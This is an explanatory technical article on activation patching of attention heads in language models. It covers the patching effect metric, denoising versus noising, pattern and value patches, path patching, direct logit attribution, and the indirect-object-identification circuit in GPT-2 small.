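# Activation patching of attention heads: how it works, what it can establish, and why it is combined with other interpretability methods

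## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to patch one?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt and saves an intermediate result, then runs the model on a second prompt, replacing the corresponding result with the saved one, and measures how much the output changes. The method is used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Among its most frequent targets are attention heads, small units that operate side by side in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the early work, has 144 heads.

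Neural networks are in some ways easy to experiment on, because anyone who has the model can inspect every number inside it and overwrite any of them mid-calculation. The numbers are unlabeled, though, so it is hard to tell what they represent. Patching partly avoids this problem, because a researcher who cannot interpret a head's output can still copy it from one run into another and see how the model's output changes.

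### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each of the model's layers in turn reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

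Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The MLP processes each position separately, so only the attention block carries information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, a competent model completes the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". (Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI.) The vector at the final "to" initially contains no information about either name, so some attention head has to bring the relevant information to that position for the model to answer "Mary".

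After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix $W_U$ to get a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Adding 10 to every logit would not change any probability, so a single logit means little by itself. The *logit difference* is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John", and it determines the ratio of their probabilities. If it is 3, the model gives "Mary" $e^3$ times the probability of "John", or about 20 times.

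### What one head computes

An attention head first computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then uses those weights to mix information from these positions.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ when it enters the layer. The head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Multiplying $x_i$ by $W_Q$ gives a *query*, and multiplying each $x_j$ by $W_K$ gives a *key*. The dot product of query and key is a score for the pair, and a softmax over all the scores yields attention weights that add up to 1. In essentially the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

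$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In the second step the head multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a *value*, adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and uses $W_O$ to bring the result back to the full length of the residual stream:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big)\, W_O$$

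The vector $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$.

To use invented numbers, suppose a head at the final "to" can draw on only three positions, with scores of 2.1 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 0 for a third token. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the values are (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "John" and (0, 0) for the third token, their weighted sum is (0.8, 0.1). (Values in a real head often have 64 or 128 numbers instead of two.) On a prompt where the names swap roles and "John" gets the large weight, the sum would be (0.1, 0.8). Patching this head means taking the output computed from (0.8, 0.1) and writing it into the run that would otherwise have produced (0.1, 0.8).

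Attention heads in real models can behave similarly to the toy example. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines a few heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the end of an IOI sentence. Over 500 prompts, those heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name, and swapping the names' roles changed the pattern of weights to match.

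All the heads in a layer do this at once, each with its own four matrices, and the attention block's output is the sum of theirs. That is not how textbooks usually present it. The original description of the transformer strings the heads' mixed values together into one long vector and multiplies by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer. With $z^h$ for head $h$'s mixed values and $W_O^h$ for its block:

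$$[z^1, z^2, \dots, z^H]\; W_O \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} z^h W_O^h$$

Each head contributes one term to this sum, so a researcher can replace that term alone. Heads in the same layer share the same input and don't receive one another's output, so changing one head's output doesn't affect the other heads in that layer. Later layers, however, take the altered stream as input and may compute something new from it.

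Attention heads are separable in the sense that their outputs are added together, but each head doesn't necessarily have its own function, and a single function may involve several heads.

### Three runs on a pair of prompts

The experiment starts from two prompts that are as alike as possible except in the detail under study. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda change the second mention of the repeated name:

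- *Clean prompt:* "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" (answer: "Mary")
- *Corrupted prompt:* "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to" (answer: "John")

The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The researcher then runs the model three times and scores each run by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The scores below are made-up round numbers.

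1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt while the researcher's code saves the output of every head. The logit difference is 3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3, so the model now favours "John" as strongly as it favoured "Mary" before.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but when the calculation reaches one chosen head, the code replaces that head's output with the saved one. Everything before that point is as it was in the corrupted run. Everything after it follows from the altered stream. The logit difference comes out at 0.

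The patching effect is the change from the second run to the third. To make effects comparable across prompts, researchers usually divide it by the whole distance between corrupted and clean:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.5$$

On this scale, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, a patch that lowered the logit difference to −3.6 would score −0.1.

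So patching this one head's output moved the model halfway from "John" to "Mary", as measured by the difference between their logits. Different changes to the logits can produce this same score, which is one reason not to conclude that the head does half the computation. Suppose "Mary" and "John" had logits of 15 and 12 in the clean run, and 12 and 15 in the corrupted run. A patch that brings both to 13.5 scores 0.5, but so does one that leaves "Mary" at 12 and lowers "John" to 12, or one that damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this kind of false positive in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking the individual logits.

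They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, because a head can easily add a fixed amount to it whatever the other heads are doing. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of the stream, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's also cancels the effect of any component that raises both equally, such as one that only signals that a name should come next.

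### Reading a grid of heads

Each patched run tests one head, so surveying GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, takes 144 patched runs for each prompt pair. Researchers then average each head's effect over many prompt pairs. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts. The results are usually shown as a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head, coloured by effect. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 5.10 is the eleventh head of the sixth layer.

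In a sparse result, most cells are close to 0. The heads in those cells either do nothing relevant or do the same thing on both prompts, and the grid doesn't show which. A few cells are clearly positive, which means that restoring the head's clean output shifts the answer towards "Mary". Some may be clearly negative, which means that restoring it makes the model do worse. Researchers choose how far a cell must stand out to count. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, mainly to avoid judging by eye.

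The order of the columns is arbitrary, so head 3 of one layer has no special connection to head 3 of the next. The rows follow the order of the layers, so a head in row 8 can use what the heads in rows 0 to 7 have written. A head's saved output comes from a run in which every earlier component was clean too, so a bright cell in a late layer may reflect work that earlier heads did and this head only passed on.

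The scores in the cells don't have to add up to 1. Two heads can both score near 1 if each carries enough to restore the answer by itself, or both score near 0 if the model needs them together.

### Denoising, noising and ablation

The experiment above is *denoising*, in which the researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for what restores the behaviour. In *noising*, the researcher patches corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. The same scale works for both if 0 stands for the unpatched run and 1 for the run that supplied the activation. If noising the head from the example lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, its effect is (2 − 3)/(−3 − 3), or about 0.17, although the same head scored 0.5 under denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as testing whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour,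 and noising as testing whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither implies the other, so the two scores can differ.

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution and seeing what the model can no longer do. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) compares it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the deficit that follows damage to it. The removed contribution still has to be replaced with another vector in the sum. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input. Resample ablation therefore differs from noising mostly in name.

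Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to what the head does. Arora notes in *The Hittite problem* that a model may well encode "no information" as a vector other than zero, in which case zeroing the head gives later layers an input that did not occur in training. Using an average can cause the same problem to a lesser degree. An activation from a real, similar prompt is less likely to cause it.

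The larger advantage of patching is that the researcher can choose which property of the prompt to vary. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect many properties of the prompt, including that it is in English, that it states where something is, and that the thing is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component removes whatever it contributed to any of these. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. Using activations from an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language and keeps the landmark.

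Patching between two prompts does not reveal components that handle only what the prompts have in common. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss any component that represents only that the answer should be a country, even if the model needs that component to answer. Ablation might catch it.

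### Where the method and its names came from

Several groups arrived at the operation within about two years, from different starting points, and most of the confusion over names dates from then.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took it from the statistics of cause and effect. In a standard example from that field, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates what the drug does through the aspirin from what it does otherwise. Vig and colleagues put heads and neurons in the place of the aspirin and studied gender bias. In their illustration, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" at 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rises to 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through one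 component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the component to the value it takes for "man", which is activation patching in all but name. (The logarithm of their ratio is a logit difference.)

"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" used longer sentences for heads than for neurons, such as one in which "she" could refer to a nurse or a farmer. It replaced only a head's attention weights $a_{ij}$, not its whole output. The paper included an early version of the 144-cell grid for GPT-2 small, with one cell per head. The strong effects clustered in the middle layers, and ten heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

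The *interchange intervention* comes from work on whether networks implement particular algorithms. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) began this work in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, where they intervened on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explained the idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and stores their sum at a particular location before adding the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This is a stricter test than a sweep over heads because the researcher has to predict the exact output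 in advance, not just see whether it changes.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced *causal tracing* and the now-familiar form of the clean, corrupted and restored runs. To corrupt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" instead of using a second prompt. They then restored one clean activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. They patched whole residual-stream states, MLP layers and attention layers, but not single heads. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same three runs, also using noise, to a newer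 kind of language model and reports recovery on a scale from 0 to 100%.

Researchers use the terminology inconsistently. Many treat "activation patching", "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "causal mediation analysis" as synonyms. Others use "causal tracing" only for the version with random noise, or for denoising in general, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping the term because of this inconsistency. "Activation patching" sometimes includes ablation as well. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues propose keeping it as a synonym for "interchange intervention", which would leave ablation as a separate operation.

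"Effect" is the most confusing of these terms because researchers use "total effect" in two ways. In mediation analysis, the *total effect* is the result of changing the whole input, and a head's *indirect effect* is the part that passes through that head. Later research on circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a behaviour, tends to define effects relative to the head. A head's *total effect* is then everything that follows from patching it, including the responses of later layers, and its *direct effect* is only what the head itself adds to the output. This research therefore uses "total effect" for what Vig and colleagues call a head's indirect effect.

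## Which part of a head is patched, and which of its effects is measured?

Replacing a head's whole output tests whether anything the head writes affects the answer. It doesn't show whether the effect depends on which tokens the head attends to or on what it copies from them, so researchers patch a smaller part of the head to separate the two. It also doesn't separate what the head itself adds to the logits from what later heads do in response. For that, researchers control which later components recompute after the patch.

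### The mixed values, at one position or at all

In practice, researchers usually patch a head's mixed values, which the head has yet to multiply by $W_O$, and not its final output. With $v_j = x_j W_V$ for the value at position $j$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad o_i = z_i W_O$$

Call the run that supplies an activation the source and the run that receives it the destination. Patching $z$ at position $i$ changes the residual stream there by

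$$\Delta x_i = \left(z_i^{\text{source}} - z_i^{\text{destination}}\right) W_O$$

$W_O$ is the same in both runs, so replacing $z$ has the same effect as replacing the head's output. In GPT-2 small, $z$ has 64 numbers and the output has 768, so $z$ takes less memory to store. For the invented head with two-number values, the patch moves $z$ from (0.1, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.1). The difference is (0.7, −0.7), which $W_O$ turns into a vector as long as the head's output.

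To isolate one head's effect, the patch has to come before the layer adds its heads' outputs together. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers and has three heads in each of the attention blocks they examined. They patched single heads just before the output projection $W_O$, where the three heads' outputs are still separate. When they patched after $W_O$, they measured the three heads' combined contribution.

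A head has an output at every position, so the researcher also chooses where to patch it. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, patches each head at all positions at once, which takes 144 runs. Its prompts are 15 tokens long, so testing every position separately would take 2,160 runs. The tutorial narrows the search by first patching the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time. On IOI prompts, the information that decides the answer is at the second mention of the repeated name in early layers, and moves to the final "to" in layers 7 and 8.

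The prompt sometimes restricts where a head can be patched. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models examples of three-token patterns such as ABA and asked them to complete another pattern. One group of heads acts at the third token of each example, so Wessel patched those heads there. A prompt with no examples has no such token, so Wessel could not test that group on it.

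### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head's output can differ between two runs because its attention weights differ, because its values differ, or both. In a *pattern patch*, the researcher replaces only the weights $a_{ij}$ and lets the head apply them to the destination's own values. In a *value patch*, the researcher replaces only the values and keeps the destination's weights. Writing $s$ for source and $d$ for destination, the full change in $z$ splits into three sums:

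$$z_i^{s} - z_i^{d} = \underbrace{\sum_j (a_{ij}^{s} - a_{ij}^{d})\, v_j^{d}}_{\text{pattern patch}} + \underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}^{d}\,(v_j^{s} - v_j^{d})}_{\text{value patch}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (a_{ij}^{s} - a_{ij}^{d})(v_j^{s} - v_j^{d})}_{\text{both}}$$

The last sum is zero unless a weight and a value differ at the same position. When it is small, the effects of the two patches should roughly add up to the effect of patching $z$, and TransformerLens finds that they do on IOI. The comparison sorts the most important heads into three groups:

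- For heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, the pattern patch has the effect and the value patch has almost none.
- For heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the value patch has the effect.
- For heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10, the pattern patch has the effect again.

In both runs, the middle heads attend from the final "to" to the second mention of the repeated name, but the name differs between them, so what the heads copy changes. The late heads attend from the final "to" to one of the two names in the first clause, and which name depends on the prompt.

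The choice of prompts partly determines this result. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to the second mention, and no position receives information from later ones, so the residual stream at the first two names is the same in both runs at every layer. A value patch therefore cannot change what head 9.9 copies from those names, and its null result is no evidence that the head's values are unimportant. The keys at the first two names are also the same in both runs, so any change in how the head divides its attention between them must come from its query.

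To see what queries, keys and values each carry, a researcher needs prompts in which all three differ. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) builds such prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Each image is a row of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter in it. The prompt asks, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" The source and destination prompts use the same shapes in different orders, with different letters, and ask about different shapes. The researchers chose the letters so that each kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different answer.

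They patched two sets of heads, which they selected by patching all 1,152 heads one at a time. *Binding heads* act at the word for the shape. *Gaze heads* act at the colon after "Answer", just before the model outputs the letter.

| Heads | What the patch replaces | Most common answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Queries (8 heads) | The letter inside the shape that the source question names | 81.0% |
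| Binding | Image keys (8 heads) | The letter in the panel where the source image has the requested shape | 83.1% |
| Binding | Queries and image keys (10 heads) | The letter in the panel that held the source's answer | 95.0% |
| Binding | Image values (16 heads) | No change | 95.4% |
| Gaze | Queries (32 heads) | The letter in the panel that held the source's answer | 74.0% |
| Gaze | Image values (32 heads) | The source image's letter in the panel the question asks about | 93.7% |

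In every row but the last, the letter comes from the destination's own image. The binding heads' queries specify which shape to find, their keys specify where each shape is, and together they select a panel. The null result for the binding heads' values is informative, unlike the one for head 9.9, because the two images contain different letters and the patch could have carried them over. The gaze heads' values carry the letters.

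A value patch can also be limited to one of the positions a head reads from. A third set of 16 heads in the same model, the *relay heads*, carries the choice of panel from the word for the shape to the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the values these heads read from all earlier tokens, the answer moved to the source's panel in 87.5% of cases. It did so in 47.3% of cases when they replaced only the values read from the word for the shape, and in 9.9% when they replaced only those read from the question mark after that word. No other single token exceeded 0.2%.

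### Heads that share keys, and heads without softmax

In GPT-2 small, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Most recent open models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models. Sharing saves memory because a model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens as it generates text. In Llama 3.1-8B, each layer has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. In Gemma 2-2B, two heads share each set.

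If a researcher overwrites one of these shared keys or values, the patch alters every head in the group, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one head. Gandikota and colleagues avoid this by leaving the shared keys alone and recomputing one head's attention scores from its own query and the source's keys, which leaves the other three heads in the group unaffected. According to Wessel, TransformerLens avoids it by making a separate copy of the key and value matrices for each query head when it loads the model.

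Patching $z$ avoids the problem because each query head still has its own attention weights, mixed values and block of $W_O$. *PeekKV* (2026) shows that the layer's output is an exact sum over query heads in these models too. A grid of $z$-patches therefore has one cell per query head and can be interpreted the same way as for GPT-2.

Hybrid models, which mix ordinary attention layers with *linear attention*, raise the question of what to count as a head. Softmax attention compares the current query with every earlier key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains how linear attention avoids this. If the exponential of a query–key product is replaced with a product $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, for some function $\phi$, the sum over earlier tokens can be accumulated as the model goes along. In its simplest form:

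$$z_i = \phi(q_i)\, S_i, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)^{\top} v_i$$

$S_i$ is a matrix of fixed size that stores everything the head keeps from the text so far. The head doesn't normalise its weights to add up to 1. The code never has to compute a weight for each earlier token, so there is no ready-made attention pattern to patch, though a researcher can still save and replace the head's output. Replacing $S_i$ changes everything the head has stored up to that point. Newer variants also erase stored information, so an earlier token's contribution can depend on the tokens that follow it.

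Heads can also be grouped differently. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), heads with separate values can share queries and keys, so a query patch would alter several heads. This is the reverse of grouped-query attention. According to *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026), linear attention typically needs fewer heads with larger states, so one cell of a patching grid may cover more of a layer's computation.

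The simplest rule is that a head is any parallel unit whose output a researcher can replace separately, and that a sweep of a hybrid model should include both softmax and linear attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that softmax attention retrieves information in these models, but that linear attention helps construct the query that determines what is retrieved. A sweep over softmax heads alone would find the heads that retrieve information but miss the components that help direct the retrieval.

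### Total and direct effects

Suppose head A directly adds 1 to the logit difference. A later head, B, reads A's output from the residual stream and adds 2 because of it. Nothing else contributes, so the clean logit difference is 3. A researcher then replaces A's output with one from a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. If B recomputes its output, its contribution disappears along with A's, and the logit difference falls by 3. If the researcher holds B's output at its clean value, the logit difference falls by only 1.

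The drop of 3 is A's total effect, and the drop of 1 is its direct effect. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect, because the model recomputes everything after the patch. Patching B alone gives an effect of 2. The two heads' total effects therefore sum to 5, more than the whole logit difference of 3, because the 2 that passes through both heads is counted twice.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calls the effect measured with B held fixed a *controlled direct effect*, a term from the statistics of cause and effect. Such an effect is always relative to what is held fixed.

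Total effects alone don't reveal how heads are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two arrangements. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and amplifies or partly cancels it. Patching one component at a time can't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to patch the connection from A to the output separately from the connection from A to B.

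### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* for this purpose. The researcher chooses an original prompt, a new prompt, one head as the sender, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. The procedure is as follows:

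1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again. Set the sender's output to its value from the new prompt, and freeze every other head's output at its value from the original prompt. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute.
3. During this run, record the value that each receiver would take given the altered stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more with no change to the sender. Set the receivers to their recorded values and let everything after them recompute.
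5. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run on the original prompt.

In the toy case, when A is the sender and the final residual stream is the receiver, B stays frozen and the logit difference falls by 1. When B is the receiver, A's own contribution to the logits stays intact, B changes as if A had changed, and the logit difference falls by 2.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route through an intermediate head but leaves routes through MLPs open. A "direct" effect in Wang and colleagues' sense therefore includes any changes the sender causes in the MLPs' outputs, and can differ from the vector that the head itself adds to the final sum.

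### Direct logit attribution

A researcher can calculate what that vector adds to the logits without any intervention, because the logits are linear in the residual stream apart from layer normalisation. Let $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ be the columns of $W_U$ for the two names, and $\sigma$ the number by which layer normalisation divides the stream. The share of head $h$ in the logit difference is then

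$$\text{DLA}_h = \frac{o^{h} \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

where $o^h$ is the head's output at the final position. Researchers call this *direct logit attribution*. It takes $\sigma$ from the actual run and treats it as fixed, although in reality $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream and would change a little if any one head changed. One run yields the shares of all 144 heads. On the eight prompts in TransformerLens' tutorial, the average logit difference is 3.55. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 account for much of it, while 10.7 and 11.10 count strongly against the right answer.

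Direct logit attribution is the observational counterpart of the direct effect. If the MLPs and $\sigma$ stay fixed, the direct effect of patching a head is the difference between its attributions in the two runs. Contributions that are the same on both prompts therefore count towards the attribution but not the direct effect. For example, a head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on both prompts has an attribution of 0.5 and a direct patching effect of 0.

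Attribution also reveals little about heads that act through other heads. In the tutorial, heads 3.0, 5.5, 6.9, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stand out only after patching, because they affect the logits mainly by changing what later heads do.

### Tracing the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. For the new prompt in each pair, they kept the sentence but used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and no answer was obvious.

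They started at the logits and worked backwards. At each step, they looked for heads that directly affected the heads they had already found.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads had a large effect at the final "to". Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference. These heads attend mainly to "Mary", and the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit. Wang and colleagues called them *Name Mover Heads*. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated each one attending entirely to one name and looked at which logits its output would raise. The name was among the top five at least 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these *Negative Name Mover Heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculated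 that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for mistakes in training.

The Name Movers seemed to copy whatever they attended to, so Wang and colleagues next asked why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". When the receiver was the Name Movers' queries, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the main effect. Patching all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these four heads *S-Inhibition Heads*, where S stands for the subject, "John". They attend mostly to the second "John".

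To find out what they pass on, the researchers patched their outputs from altered sentences. In some, the names were different but the repeated name was in the same place. In others, the repeated name was the same but its first mention had moved. Moving it took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while using different names only lowered it to 2.45. With both kinds of information reversed, it was −3.16. They summarised the results as

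$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is the same for the identity of the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. So the S-Inhibition Heads pass on mainly the location of the name to avoid, and to a lesser extent the name itself.

Tracing back from the S-Inhibition Heads' values led to four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues call them *Duplicate Token Heads*. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token just after it, as *induction heads* do. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. In IOI, later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" has occurred before and where,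 rather than to continue a sequence, although Wang and colleagues did not work out how. When they also traced the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, they found weaker heads of both types (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9).

An induction head can find the earlier B only if its key at B's position contains the information that A came before B. Heads 2.2 and 4.11, which Wang and colleagues called *Previous Token Heads*, supply this by copying information from each token to the next.

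Ablating all three Name Movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these to the circuit as *Backup Name Mover Heads*, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Copies information about "John" to the next position |
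| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Provides the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
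| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Contributes more after the Name Movers are ablated |

The researchers tested some of these roles outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that behaved most like induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to earlier copies of the current token. Head 0.10 did not stand out, so the evidence for its label is weaker.

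Path patching measures each connection while most of the model stays as it was on the original prompt. The effect of a Name Mover might be different once an S-Inhibition Head has changed. Kadu and colleagues tested this by setting both heads' outputs at once. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when the S-Inhibition Head's output is $u$ and the Name Mover's is $v$, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. They computed

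$$Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

which is zero if the two contributions simply add up. In the median run, its typical size (the root mean square) was 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest single deviation in a run had a median of 17.4%. So the two outputs combine almost additively on average. The test doesn't cover how S-Inhibition Heads change what a Name Mover writes, because Kadu and colleagues set the Name Mover's output themselves.

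### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether a list of heads explains a behaviour. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. They left all the MLPs in place. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later MLPs together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task without them.

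*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model, which means that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. (Such scores also depend on how the researcher ablates the other heads.)

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model has two independent sets of heads that can each do the task, either set is faithful by itself. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

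$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. There are too many subsets to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. The difference was small for random subsets and when they removed a whole class. When they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to $K$, they found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit fails this test. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, which made it hard to say what was missing.

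*Minimality* requires every head to contribute something. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

For example, with the other three S-Inhibition Heads already removed, removing head 8.10 reduced the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head met the threshold, but that was only 1% of the original logit difference. Removing head 11.9, for instance, lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

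Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three weaker heads found through keys. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the circuit with twice as many heads. It did worse on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, and about equally badly in the worst-case search. The larger circuit therefore better describes what the model does when some heads are missing, but the tests don't show that it is the full account.

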